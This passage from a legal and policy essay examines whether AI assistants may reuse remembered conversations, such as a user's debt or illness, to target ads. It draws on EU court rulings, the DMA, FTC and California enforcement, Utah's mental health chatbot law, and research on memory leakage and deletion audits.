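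On the second factor, Helbing's *Principles Relating to Processing* explains that the relevant expectations are those people could reasonably have had when the company collected the data. This partly answers Diamantis's worry that companies can change expectations in small steps. Users may be used to loan ads by 2028, but that would not change what someone could have expected when they asked for a budget in 2025. This rule offers less protection for new conversations.

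Financial distress can count under the third factor, because Article 6(4) mentions special categories and criminal records only as particular examples of sensitive data. The fourth factor is hard to apply to an ad auction, because the company has to judge the consequences before it knows which ad will win. It could deal with this by never using certain memories to target whole kinds of ads, such as ads for loans.

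The lender's ad would probably fail the test, and the post about rent relief might pass. An ad for hiking boots, based on an old conversation about trails, is harder to judge because it is unlikely to hurt anyone, but advertising is a very different purpose from planning a walk. The GDPR assigns no weights to the factors, and the company applies them first, so a user may learn that the company judged its own plan leniently only if a regulator or court reviews the assessment.

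### Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt: what a free service needs

To join Facebook, users had to accept terms that let Meta collect data about them from other websites and from its other services, such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta linked this data to their Facebook accounts and used it for ads. In February 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Meta to stop doing this without consent. It considered the terms an abuse of Meta's dominant position. Meta challenged the order, and a court in Düsseldorf asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the GDPR.

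The judgment of July 4, 2023 (case C-252/21) is mainly about legal bases. Meta argued that it needed the data to perform its contract with users. The Court replied that a use has to be "objectively indispensable" to the service the user signed up for. It isn't enough for the terms to mention the use or for the use to be helpful. The Court thought Meta could probably offer Facebook without personalized content. It also thought Meta didn't need data from Instagram to offer Facebook, since people can use either service without the other.

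Meta also relied on its legitimate interests. The Court accepted that direct marketing can be a legitimate interest, but it held that users' interests override Meta's because users "cannot reasonably expect" Facebook to personalize ads with their data without consent, even though the service is free.

The Court's conclusion makes more sense if a reasonable expectation is a standard for what a company may do rather than a prediction of what it will do, since many Facebook users must have known by 2023 that their activity affected their ads. On that reading, a company can't establish a legitimate interest just by showing that people already assumed it was using their data, as Meta's Christy Harris argued they did with AI chats.

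The remaining option was consent, which the Court held that even a dominant company can validly obtain, though its dominance is a factor in judging whether people were free to refuse. People must be able to refuse individual uses of their data that the service doesn't need and still use the service. The company must offer those who refuse an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The Court also considered it appropriate to ask for separate consent to use data from outside Facebook.

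For an assistant, this reasoning separates remembering what a user said from using it for advertising. Someone who turns on memory so that they don't have to explain their rent again can fairly claim that remembering it is part of the service. The loan ad isn't part of the service, because the assistant could do the budget just as well without it.

The facts of the case limit how far the judgment reaches. Truth on the Market's *The CJEU’s Decision in Meta’s Competition Case* (2023) warned that the case concerned data from outside Facebook, not data that Facebook collected directly. On this view, applying the judgment to ChatGPT requires caution, because the conversations and the ads are in the same product. The judgment fits Meta AI better. Panopticon's *As Meta awoke one day from uneasy dreams it found itself transformed…*, a legal blog post written days after the judgment, expected the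 greatest effect on companies that use data from one product to target ads in another.

### Schrems v Meta: how much data, and for how long

In the second case, Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner, sued Meta in 2014. Meta received data about his visits to other websites through tools such as embedded "like" buttons, which send data even if nobody clicks them. Some of the sites were for gay people, and Meta could use such data to identify his interest in sensitive topics and target ads at him. He had never mentioned his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile, but in February 2019 he mentioned it at a public panel discussion in Vienna while criticizing Meta's use of data.

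Austria's Supreme Court asked whether Meta could use all its data about a person for ads, and whether Schrems's remark about his sexual orientation at the panel let Meta use other information about it. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered no to both in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024). Under data minimization, the GDPR's rule that companies may process only the data they need for a purpose, a social network may not combine everything it has about someone for targeted ads with no time limit and no distinction between types of data. The Court accepted that Schrems may have made his orientation public, but held that this didn't allow Meta to use other data about it, such as which sites he visited.

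According to the National Law Review's *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data* (2024), the Court held that keeping users' data indefinitely for targeted ads interferes disproportionately with their rights. It took a similar view of using all the data regardless of how sensitive it is. An assistant would have both problems if it kept "behind on rent" available to advertisers for as long as the account existed, in the same pool as "likes hiking".

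The Court left national courts to decide how long is too long. They could allow, for example, a month for overdue rent and two years for an interest in hiking. noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, argues in *CJEU* (2024) that the limits apply even to users who consent to personalized ads. noyb was on the winning side, but its argument is sound because data minimization applies whatever legal basis a company relies on. Meta denied using special categories of data to target ads, according to Silicon UK's *Top EU Court Says Meta Must Limit Data For Ad Targeting*.

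When the case returned to Austria, both lower courts had already sided with Meta on personalized ads. Their reasoning was the best legal defense of reuse in the dispute. They held that personalized ads are part of the contract because users agree to them in return for using Facebook without paying, the terms explain this clearly, and the bargain is neither unusual nor immoral.

The Austrian Supreme Court rejected this in *6 Ob 189/24y* (2025). It reasoned that personalizing ads is a service to advertisers and a way for Meta to finance Facebook, not part of the service that the user is supposed to receive. The court ordered Meta to stop processing Schrems's data for personalized ads. The order covers both data he gave Facebook and data from elsewhere, so this court, at least, did not limit the European ruling to outside data.

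The argument also applies to an assistant. The company helps the user who is behind on rent make a budget, and it also supplies the lender with a likely customer. Ads may fund the budgeting help, but that doesn't make choosing the lender's ad part of that help.

However, the judgment concerns only one person and facts from before November 2023, when Meta began offering a paid subscription without personalized ads. The court did not decide whether that offer made users' consent valid. The case also gives other users little encouragement to sue. It took 11 years and cost more than €200,000, and Schrems received €500 in damages, according to noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025).

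Neither case settled how purpose limitation applies to ads. The Austrian judges based their question about the panel discussion partly on that rule, but the formal answer in *Case C-446/21, Schrems* (2024) interprets only the exception for information people have made public. Schrems also argued in Austria that reusing tracking data for ads broke purpose limitation. The Austrian Supreme Court didn't need to decide that point because Meta had no legal basis anyway.

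### When a conversation mixes debt and illness

The GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing special categories of data, such as health data, unless an exception applies. For ads, the realistic exception is explicit consent. In the Bundeskartellamt case, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, even one sensitive item bars it from processing any of the data unless an exception applies.

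The Austrian Supreme Court rejected Meta's defense that it didn't deliberately look for sensitive data or distinguish it from other data. Meta's systems collected data from medical, political and dating sites along with other data, so the court treated the whole operation as processing of special categories of personal data.

This could matter a great deal for assistants, because people rarely separate their health from their money when they explain a problem. For the user who lost their job because of a back injury and now owes rent, Meta's list of excluded topics covers the injury but not the rent. If a company fed that whole conversation into its ad system in the EU, the injury could bring the rent under the stricter rule too. The company might reply that it had first extracted a separate entry, "behind on rent", and used only that. Neither judgment dealt with such a system, and the reply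 would be weak if the system had to process the injury for advertising in order to remove it.

The rule also protects people who never used the product. The Court of Justice held that it applies whether the sensitive information concerns the user or someone else. If a woman asks an assistant about her brother's depression, her own consent doesn't allow the company to use information about his illness for ads.

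### The Digital Markets Act and the fine against Meta

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) adds a stricter rule for "gatekeepers", the largest platform companies, which the European Commission designates along with particular services they run. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs the user's consent to combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other services, or to use data from one in the other when it provides them separately. It must offer the user a specific choice, and it cannot rely on a contract or its legitimate interests instead of consent. If the user refuses, it may not ask again for the same purpose for a year.

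The Commission can designate virtual assistants under the DMA, which would bring them under this rule, but it had not designated any by the end of 2025. An assistant that is not designated can still come under the rule, because the rule covers data used in either direction between a gatekeeper's designated service and its other services.

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are gatekeepers under the DMA, and Instagram and Google Search are designated services. Using a Meta AI conversation to choose an Instagram ad, or a Gmail message to choose an ad in Search, would therefore appear to require consent in the EU. Meta could argue that an assistant built into Instagram is part of Instagram, but that would be hard to defend for a conversation in WhatsApp. OpenAI was not a gatekeeper at the end of 2025. Even if it were, the rule would have less bearing on the use of ChatGPT's memory to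 choose ads in ChatGPT, because the information stays in one service. Meta and Google have both left the EU out of some of these uses, but neither has given the DMA as its reason.

On April 23, 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million under Article 5(2). Starting in November 2023, Meta had required Facebook and Instagram users in the EU to either consent to the combination of their data for personalized ads or pay a monthly subscription for a version without ads. The Commission found that this did not give users the choice the DMA requires, which is a service that uses less of their data but is otherwise equivalent. The finding covered the period from March 2024, when the obligations took effect, to November 2024, when Meta introduced a free option with less personalized ads. Meta objected that forcing it to change its business model amounted to a tariff worth billions of dollars.

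The Commission continued to examine the new option. In December 2025, it announced that Meta had committed to giving EU users, from January 2026, a clearer choice between sharing all their data for fully personalized ads and sharing less for ads with more limited personalization.

The DMA decision and the Bundeskartellamt judgment put different weight on payment. The Court had mentioned an alternative "for an appropriate fee", which Meta could cite to defend its subscription. The Commission, applying a different law, insisted on an equivalent service that used less data. This difference matters to someone who can't pay their rent, for whom a monthly fee is hardly an alternative. A gatekeeper that put ads in an assistant could more easily satisfy the Commission with a version that had contextual ads and every feature than with an ad-free version that allowed fewer messages.

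The Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would also loosen parts of the GDPR. It would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, unless the person's interests override theirs or another law requires consent. A model that ranks ads is an AI system, so a company might try to use this provision to justify ads based on memory. It would still have to overcome the Court's view that users' interests outweigh Facebook's in personalized advertising. The package would also make it easier to reuse data for scientific research, but as proposed it doesn't treat advertising as automatically compatible with an earlier purpose.

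### Where the law and contextual integrity disagree

Purpose limitation and contextual integrity have much in common. The compatibility test considers the setting, the relationship between the person and the company, the kind of information and what might happen to the person, all of which Nissenbaum would also ask about. Both approaches count against the lender's ad.

The company writes the purpose, but the norms of budgeting help exist whether or not the company mentions them. KC and colleagues show how much a broad purpose can cover, using a hypothetical cancer survivor who tells a chatbot that they fear the disease will return. National law lets this person withhold the old diagnosis from an insurer. Later, they ask the same chatbot to help with an insurance form. The chatbot draws on its memory to draft answers that never mention cancer but do refer to regular hospital visits and a "health-related"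 career break. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk.

If the chatbot's declared purpose is "personalised assistance", using the memory to fill in the form falls within that purpose. Yet the person spoke about cancer to get support, and the information then counted against them in an insurance decision. One could object that such a vague purpose isn't "specified", or that the chatbot should have treated the form as a new purpose. KC and colleagues accept that the second objection would succeed if the law tied purposes to the setting in which someone shared the information, but they argue that the GDPR doesn't require that link.

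A company could word its purpose broadly enough to cover ads too. "To provide and support our services" might cover nearly anything, including ads, since they support the service financially. But even if that purpose were accepted, the company would still need a legal basis, and the European courts ruled out contract and legitimate interests for personalized ads on Facebook.

The gap between the GDPR and contextual integrity is wider when the company relies on consent. Suppose a user in Germany clicks "yes" to personalized ads while planning a vacation. The question is clear, the user can refuse without penalty, and the company deletes old data on schedule. Eight months later, the user loses their job and asks the assistant for help with a budget, and a lender wins the ad space partly because of the assistant's memory. The company may have complied with the GDPR throughout. Under contextual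 integrity, it would still have to justify using a request for help against the interests of the person who made it. It could do so more easily if it had asked for consent again when the conversation turned to debt, or had kept information about debt out of the ad system.

Hiding betting ads from someone recovering from a gambling disorder fits the purpose for which they confided in the assistant. But a gambling disorder is health information, so under the GDPR the company would probably still need the person's explicit consent. That requirement seems reasonable, since asking "Shall we hide gambling ads everywhere?" takes one sentence and lets the person refuse. However, people who never see the question won't get the protection.

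## American precedents and chatbot laws

The United States has no general federal rule of purpose limitation, so an American company may usually put information to a new use unless a state law, an industry-specific law or its own promises prohibit it. Federal regulators have therefore relied mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, the ban on deceptive and unfair practices that EPIC's coalition cited against Meta. Under this law, a company deceives people if it misstates an important fact or misleadingly omits one.

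### Twitter: phone numbers for security, used for ads

In 2013, Twitter, now X, began asking users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts. One reason it gave users, according to the FTC, was "Safeguard your account." Until September 2019, Twitter also used these details to target ads. An advertiser could upload a list of its customers' phone numbers or email addresses, or import one from a data broker, and Twitter would show the advertiser's ads to matching users. OpenAI now offers advertisers a similar matching service in ChatGPT.

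The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) gives separate figures for Twitter's three security purposes.

| Why Twitter asked | Counting from | Users who gave a number or address |
|---|---|---|
| To text a code to users when they logged in | May 2013 | About 2 million |
| To help users who had lost their passwords | June 2015 | About 37 million |
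| To let users back in after suspicious activity | September 2014 | About 104 million |

The largest group had the least choice, because Twitter could restrict an account and demand a number or address before restoring full access.

In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million without admitting or denying the allegations. That was about $1.07 per user, or 18 days of Twitter's 2019 advertising revenue. The payment was a penalty for breaking an FTC order Twitter had accepted in 2011, which forbade it to misrepresent how it protected users' private information. A company with no earlier order would not have faced this penalty. Meta is under an FTC order too, so a misleading statement about its AI chats could cost it more than it would cost a newcomer.

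*Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, bars Twitter from using contact details for ads if it obtained them for security before the order took effect. Twitter may still use the same phone number if the user also gave it separately. If Twitter collects a number for security later, the order doesn't ban using it for ads, and the main restriction is that Twitter must not mislead people about how it targets them. The order also requires Twitter to offer secure logins that don't need a phone number and to assess the privacy risks of each new practice.

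Twitter's wrong was therefore breaking its promise. Three of the government's charges under the FTC Act were that Twitter told people it wanted their details for security and didn't tell them about the ads. The fourth was closer to an objection to the reuse itself. Twitter had signed up to Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring data from Europe that prohibited using data for incompatible purposes. The government alleged that advertising was incompatible with account security. But this was still a charge of deception, since the rule bound Twitter only because it had publicly claimed to follow it.

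Twitter's privacy policy did say that it could use contact information for advertising. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, rejected this defense in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2022), arguing that users don't have to search a long policy for provisions that contradict what the company told them directly. The FTC also advised other businesses that a privacy policy or buried disclaimer can't take back what they tell users elsewhere.

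The order may not last its full 20 years. In June 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for public comments on a petition from X to set it aside or end it in December 2026. X argued that everyone responsible had left, that the order cost it millions of dollars for protections other rules already required, and that removing it would help American leadership in AI. MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reported that privacy groups opposed the petition and 12 states supported it. The FTC does not appear to have announced a decision. In December 2025, it set aside an order against the AI writing service Rytr, partly because of the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

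### BetterHelp: answers from people seeking therapy

BetterHelp, an online counseling service that charged $60 to $90 a week, asked new customers whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts and whether they took medication. During signup, it repeatedly promised to use and disclose their health data only for limited purposes, such as counseling. According to the FTC, it then gave people's email addresses, IP addresses and information from the questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising.

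In one campaign, BetterHelp gave Facebook the email addresses of people who had been in therapy before, so Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp's ads. The FTC alleged that this helped bring in tens of thousands of paying customers. In 2023, BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in partial refunds without admitting the allegations.

BetterHelp broke a promise, as Twitter had, but the FTC also charged that using and disclosing health information without people's express consent was unfair in itself, as WilmerHale's *FTC Continues Enforcement Focus on the Use and Disclosure of Health Information* (2023) explains. On that theory, BetterHelp would have broken the law even if it had promised nothing. According to ZwillGen, the FTC also considered the mere fact that someone had registered with BetterHelp to be health information.

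The FTC's *Decision and Order* against BetterHelp defines health information to include anything inferred from it, so the company can't avoid the rule by sharing the label "probably depressed" instead of a person's answers. If a regulator applied that definition to an assistant, it would cover much of what the assistant's memory contains. But the order restricts disclosure to third parties, and its definition of a third party excludes BetterHelp itself. Meta, OpenAI and Google mostly choose ads with their own systems and keep the conversations from advertisers, so an order with the same wording would leave most of that targeting in place.

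### What if the company discloses the reuse?

If an assistant displayed "We may use this conversation to choose ads" above the box where a user types how much rent they owe, a charge like the one against Twitter would probably fail. Yet a loan ad based on that conversation could harm the user just as much as it would without the notice. The law on deception also gives companies a reason to promise less. Twitter faced a charge because it gave a specific reason for wanting a phone number, and a company that gave a vaguer reason might have avoided one.

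Of the three products, Google's is closest to the Twitter case, because some people connected Gmail while the policy still ruled out ads based on their email. Google could argue that it changed the policy openly, whereas Twitter used phone numbers for ads while telling people they were for security. That difference matters, but less for emails that Search had already read under the old promise. Meta is in a stronger position because it gave notice and excluded earlier conversations. OpenAI appears to have made no comparable promise about memory before ChatGPT had ads.

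An assistant's own words could also count as a promise. If it asks "How much rent do you owe, so I can work out your budget?", it gives the user a reason for the question, much as Twitter's prompt did. A regulator could argue that an ad setting elsewhere doesn't correct the impression that the figure is only for the budget. But users like the one in the job-loss example often volunteer the figure, and then the assistant may not have made a promise to enforce.

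When a company openly discloses the reuse, an unfairness claim is stronger than a deception claim because it requires injury rather than a misleading statement. An expensive loan could be a substantial injury, but OpenAI would point out that Americans can avoid the ad by turning off a setting. The FTC would also have to show that memory caused the injury, which is difficult with the existing evidence on persuasion. The Twitter and BetterHelp cases both settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's theories were right.

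### California and the reader who didn't expect it

California's rule is closer to the European one. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and its regulations, a business can use personal information for purposes that fit the consumer's reasonable expectations. Those expectations depend on the consumer's relationship with the business, the kind of information, how the business got it, and how clear and prominent its disclosures were. A business can also use the information for another purpose it discloses, if that purpose is compatible with the context in which it collected the information. For any other purpose, it needs consent.

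More is permitted by default because a company doesn't need one of the GDPR's legal bases for every use. But disclosing a purpose isn't enough to make it acceptable, since disclosure is only one consideration. If a user mentions a debt while asking for help with a budget, the user's relationship with the company and the sensitivity of the debt count against showing a loan ad. A prominent notice in the conversation would count in the company's favor, much more than a sentence on a help page would.

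California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, applied the purpose limitation principle in a case against Healthline, a health information website. The site shared the titles of articles people had read with advertisers. Some titles suggested that the reader had a condition such as HIV, Crohn's disease or multiple sclerosis, according to Fenwick's *California AG Secures Record $1.55M CCPA Settlement Against Healthline*. HIPAA Journal reported that Bonta objected to the targeted ads and to the inferences outsiders could draw from the titles, neither of which readers would have expected.

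Healthline agreed in July 2025 to pay $1.55 million, then the largest settlement under the CCPA. It admitted no wrongdoing, according to Steptoe. PPC Land reported that two WilmerHale lawyers considered the settlement the first time a state regulator had focused on the CCPA's purpose limitation principle rather than on purely procedural failures.

In the Healthline case, the reuse itself was one of the alleged wrongs. Even without a promise from Healthline, a reader of an article on multiple sclerosis could argue that they hadn't expected advertisers to learn about it. An assistant's memory often contains far more information about a person. The reader of the article might be a student or a worried friend, while a user who asks an assistant to plan their week around their treatment has said that they are ill.

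But the settlement doesn't establish that California forbids ads based on an assistant's memory. Healthline shared information with other companies, allegedly even after readers had opted out, and, according to Kelley Drye's *California AG focuses on contracts, opt-outs, and consumer disclosures in Healthline settlement* (2025), had inadequate contracts with some of them. The case therefore doesn't show whether the purpose charge would succeed against a company that kept the data in-house and honored every opt-out. No later California case appears to have applied the principle to an AI assistant's memory.

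### Utah's law on mental health chatbots, clause by clause

In 2025, Utah passed HB 452, a law that directly restricts choosing ads based on what people tell some chatbots. The table applies the clauses of Utah Code's *Restrictions on advertising* (2025) to someone who tells a mental health chatbot that overdue rent is keeping them awake.

| Clause | What it requires of the chatbot's supplier | Effect in the example |
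|---|---|---|
| (1) | Clearly label any ad in the conversation and disclose any sponsorship, affiliation or deal behind it | A lender's ad needs a label, and the user has to learn that the lender paid |
| (2)(a) | Don't use the user's input to decide whether to show an ad, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself | The user's worry can't trigger an ad |
| (2)(b) | Don't use the input to decide what to advertise | The supplier can't choose a loan over a mattress because of the rent |
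| (2)(c) | Don't use the input to customize how an ad appears | The supplier can't add "Sleep soundly tonight" to a loan ad |

Clause (2) is stricter than a ban on using memory. It also covers the current conversation, so it prohibits contextual ads as well as personalized ones. ChatGPT's generic ads in Europe, which depend on the current chat, would break this rule if ChatGPT were a mental health chatbot. The supplier could still show every user the same labeled ad.

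The exception lets the supplier use a conversation to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. A user who has just described a panic attack could see an offer for a paid plan as a result. The exception appears only in the clause on whether to show an ad, so on a literal reading the supplier still can't tailor the offer's wording to the panic attack. But showing the offer at that moment may be persuasive enough even without tailored wording.

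Read literally, the clause would also seem to forbid protective exclusions, such as hiding a casino's ad from someone who mentions a gambling problem, because the decision whether to show the ad uses the person's input. It would seem to forbid showing a user an ad for a rent-relief scheme because they are behind on rent, too. A supplier could avoid the casino problem by showing no casino ads to anyone, which would be sensible for a mental health chatbot anyway.

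The law covers only mental health chatbots and users in Utah. People also confide in general assistants, but someone who tells one about their sleepless nights probably gets no protection from the law, because coverage depends on the type of product rather than how the person uses it. The information and the risk are the same in both cases.

### Which bills in 2026 would restrict ads based on chats?

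State legislators have become very interested in chatbots, though seldom because of ads. Gluck and Fryc (2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot bills across 34 states in the August version of the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, published by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. By November, the think tank counted nearly 126 across 37. Some proposals would ban companies from selling chat logs or using what people type for advertising (Gluck and Fryc, 2026, *Common Chatbot Provisions*), but few such restrictions have become law.

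| Law or bill | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 (2025) | Ads in mental health chatbots, and sharing chat logs for advertising | Enacted |
| State laws on teenagers' privacy (2026) | Targeted paid ads to teenagers, with varying scope | Enacted in some states |
| Utah HB 438 (2026) | Ads in chatbot conversations, and using minors' data for ads | Failed |
| Federal proposal (June 2026) | Selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems | Proposed |

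The failed Utah bill is the most interesting of these because it would have gone beyond mental health. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), it would have restricted the use of minors' data for advertising or for training AI, so it would have done little for an adult who was behind on rent. Inside Privacy (2026) described the new state laws on ads to teenagers, but these are not specifically about chatbots.

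*US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a federal proposal to ban the sale of health data from AI chatbots. The ban would stop a company from selling a user's diagnosis to a data broker, but it might not stop the company from using that diagnosis to choose ads on its own site. It also would not cover information outside health, such as a user's debts.

Two laws from the autumn of 2026 got more attention. In September, California required chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. In October, New York banned 12 kinds of "unsafe" features in companion chatbots used by minors, starting January 1, 2027 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Both are mainly child-safety laws, so an adult in either state who wants to keep an assistant's memory out of ads still has to rely on general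 privacy and consumer law.

Levy also reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October under their general consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had harmed children and deceived adults.

### Objections: cost, free services and fifty sets of rules

Companies argue that state chatbot laws are expensive to follow. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns of statutory damages, class actions and investigations by attorneys general, and notes that a business that licenses a chatbot from someone else may not fully know what the chatbot can do. A hospital with a licensed assistant could be liable for an ad system it didn't design. New York began enforcing its law about nine weeks after signing it.

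These costs are a better argument against audits and age checks than against a limit on ads. A company can comply with a rule like Utah's by not connecting the chatbot to its ad system, which takes less work than connecting it, so the main cost is lost revenue.

That loss matters most for free services. Someone who can't pay BetterHelp $60 a week may turn to a free chatbot, and Utah prevents its developer from selling even the contextual ads that could help fund it. The developer may have to charge users, find a grant or show everyone the same ads, which would probably earn less. The exception for ads promoting the chatbot itself helps only if some users can afford a paid version. A narrower law could allow ads based on the current conversation and ban those based on stored information, but on a mental health chatbot that would permit a loan ad directly below a message expressing despair.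 The narrower rule makes more sense for a general assistant, where many conversations are about dinner or hiking.

The complaint about conflicting state rules is stronger. The Future of Privacy Forum identified 11 ways that bills define a chatbot. Some depend on what a system can do and others on how a company markets it. Retaining information about the user between sessions is one of the criteria in New York's first companion chatbot law, from 2025, so a memory feature could help bring an assistant under that law. A company might have to treat the same product as a companion in New York, a general assistant in Utah, and a customer-service tool, which many bills exempt, in another state.

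For ads, a company can often comply with differing state laws by following the strictest one everywhere, since no state requires companies to use private conversations to sell things. That could become harder if state protections conflicted. One state might require a chatbot to hide gambling ads from users who mention an addiction, while Utah's wording seems to forbid using the conversation to decide which ads to show. A federal law could set one standard, but Congress has passed little on AI, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate it.

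The First Amendment is another obstacle. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors. The law had let others use the same records for purposes such as research, which weakened the state's claim that it was protecting privacy. A company could argue that a ban on using chats for ads likewise singles out marketing. A chatbot law would be more likely to survive if it limited every use that doesn't help the user, including advertising, and let people consent to the uses they want.

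## Whether limits on memory hold in practice

A law or setting that allows some uses of memory and forbids others works only if the company can separate the two. Suppose the user who is behind on rent agrees to ads based on their interest in hiking, but not to ads based on their money troubles. The company may store both facts on adjacent lines of the same memory.

### Stores, labels, checks, filters and deletion

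The simplest limit is to keep the assistant's memory in one database and let the ad system read only another, which holds data such as clicks on ads. This works well for keeping all memory out of ads. But a company that wants to use some memories for ads, such as a user's interest in hiking, needs a way to choose which facts to copy across.

Each fact in an assistant's memory could carry a label giving its source and permitted uses, such as "behind on rent, from a budgeting chat, for budgeting only". A permission check would then read the label before any system retrieves the fact. The timing matters because filtering a model's output can't undo the model's exposure to forbidden information, as Liu (2026) argues in *Authorization Before Context*. For example, an ad system that has read about the overdue rent could rank a lender higher without producing any text to filter.

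Liu's rule labels each fact with the people present when the assistant recorded it. The assistant may use the fact later only if everyone in the current conversation is on that label. If the user mentions their rent in private and then plans a vacation in a group chat with their sister, the assistant can't use the rent there. No forbidden fact reached the model in any of 79 synthetic scenarios, though Liu acknowledges that this follows from the rule's design. The rule covers only who sees a fact, so a company would need a further rule about purpose to keep the rent out of its own ad system.

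Checks that rely on source labels have trouble with summaries. When a summary merges facts from several conversations, the source of each sentence is lost, so Liu's system withholds the summary from everyone but its owner. If OpenAI relied on labels, it would have to track the source of each part of ChatGPT's running summary of a user or keep the whole summary out of ad targeting.

Sensitive-category filters sort facts by topic instead of source. They cover only the topics on the company's list, which may not include debt. When a user deletes a fact, the company also has to delete whatever it derived from that fact. Deleting the chat about rent, for example, should also remove the line in the summary and any ad label such as "likely to want a loan".

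A purpose label also requires software to recognize when the purpose has changed. Tonni tested this on 24 fictional pairs of requests, half of which continued the same task. A method based on embeddings, which many assistants use to search memory, classified 23 of the 24 pairs as the same task. A language model recognized 11 of the 12 real continuations and rejected all 12 of the other pairs. The test was small, and an AI system helped write the answer key.

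### CIMemories: does the model share only what the task needs?

Even with good labels, an assistant often has to judge which memories suit a task. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested this judgment in *CIMemories*, using contextual integrity. All seven researchers worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab.

The researchers generated ten fictional people with an average of 147 personal details each, about matters such as health, money, housing and legal trouble. Each person had about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. To decide which details belonged in which message, they had GPT-5 answer as three kinds of people, who cared a great deal, somewhat or very little about privacy. They scored only the details on which all three answers agreed.

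The model under test received all of a person's memories and wrote a message to a recipient such as a landlord. Another model then checked which details the message stated outright. The violation rate is the share of details that appeared in at least one message where they didn't belong, across five attempts at every task. Completeness is the average share of necessary details that the model included.

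| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

In one violation, a message to a landlord about a lease mentioned that the tenant's nursing license had been suspended. GPT-4o had the fewest violations, partly because it shared less of everything. Telling GPT-5 to share the bare minimum reduced its violations, but also made it leave out more of what the recipient needed.

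The violation rate is a worst-case measure, so it rises with use. If a detail has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each of 200 messages, it has an 18% chance of appearing at least once. GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. A user who sends one message faces much less risk than the rates in the table imply, but an assistant with memory is meant to be used for years.

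These models date from 2025 or earlier, and no scores for the leading models of late 2026 appear to be public. Newer work shows that training can improve or worsen the results. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a method that kept a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% without it. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training for helpfulness can make a model worse at keeping private details out of messages where they don't belong.

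CIMemories tests what models disclose in messages, not how companies select ads. A model with a perfect score could still run on a service whose ad system reads every memory. A company could also keep all memory away from advertisers while its model disclosed a user's illness in a message to a landlord.

### What five commercial assistants kept after deletion

Jarin and colleagues found in their FORGETMENOT audit that assistants store more than they show users. In June and July 2026, the researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika over about 3,800 sessions. They invented two people with details drawn from 83 types of personal information, choosing unusual details that an assistant was unlikely to guess. They chatted with each assistant as these people, then asked what information it had about them, both directly and with trick questions.

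When the researchers deleted everything and asked again, the assistants revealed much less, but all five still revealed something. The surviving details included some about health and self-harm. An audit like this can prove that a fact survived deletion but not that it is gone, because an assistant may hold something it doesn't reveal, and a label in an ad system would never appear in the conversation.

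When pasted text contained words like "remember", Copilot also stored 25% more, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more. A user who pastes a landlord's letter reading "Please remember that rent is due Friday" may create a memory without meaning to. In a separate demonstration, Gemini leaked stored details to an outside email recipient at a rate of 31.9%.

### Can a preview explain a permission?

A company could preview a memory setting by showing users one example of what it allows and one of what it blocks. Tonni checked every possible preview of a rule that let an assistant recall a desk purchase and use it for recommendations within the original task. Of the 39 previews, 36 used a blocked example that no available rule would have allowed, such as inferring the buyer's personality. On average, a preview was consistent with 3.2 of the six possible rules. None was enough to identify the right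 rule, though three well-chosen examples would have been.

An ad setting could easily have the same flaw. For example, it might say, "We may use your interest in hiking to show you boots. We will never give advertisers your name." The second sentence is true whatever the user chooses, so it doesn't explain what the setting changes. A user who is behind on rent needs to know whether the setting allows loan ads.

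In the pilot, ten people wrongly predicted what their own rule would do or were unsure, and none of them said the outcomes matched what they wanted. Nine of the other ten said the outcomes did match. The prototype used scripted replies, so the study doesn't show whether a real assistant would follow the rule or whether better previews would help.

### How permitted facts add up to a forbidden one

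A user may fully understand a memory setting and still be exposed, because a system can infer a blocked fact from allowed ones. In the insurance example from KC and colleagues, hospital visits and a career break pointed to a cancer that was not on the form. Reviewing any single step would miss such a harm, which they call compositional if each step is lawful, the harm depends on every step, and the result breaks the norms of the context where the person first shared the information.

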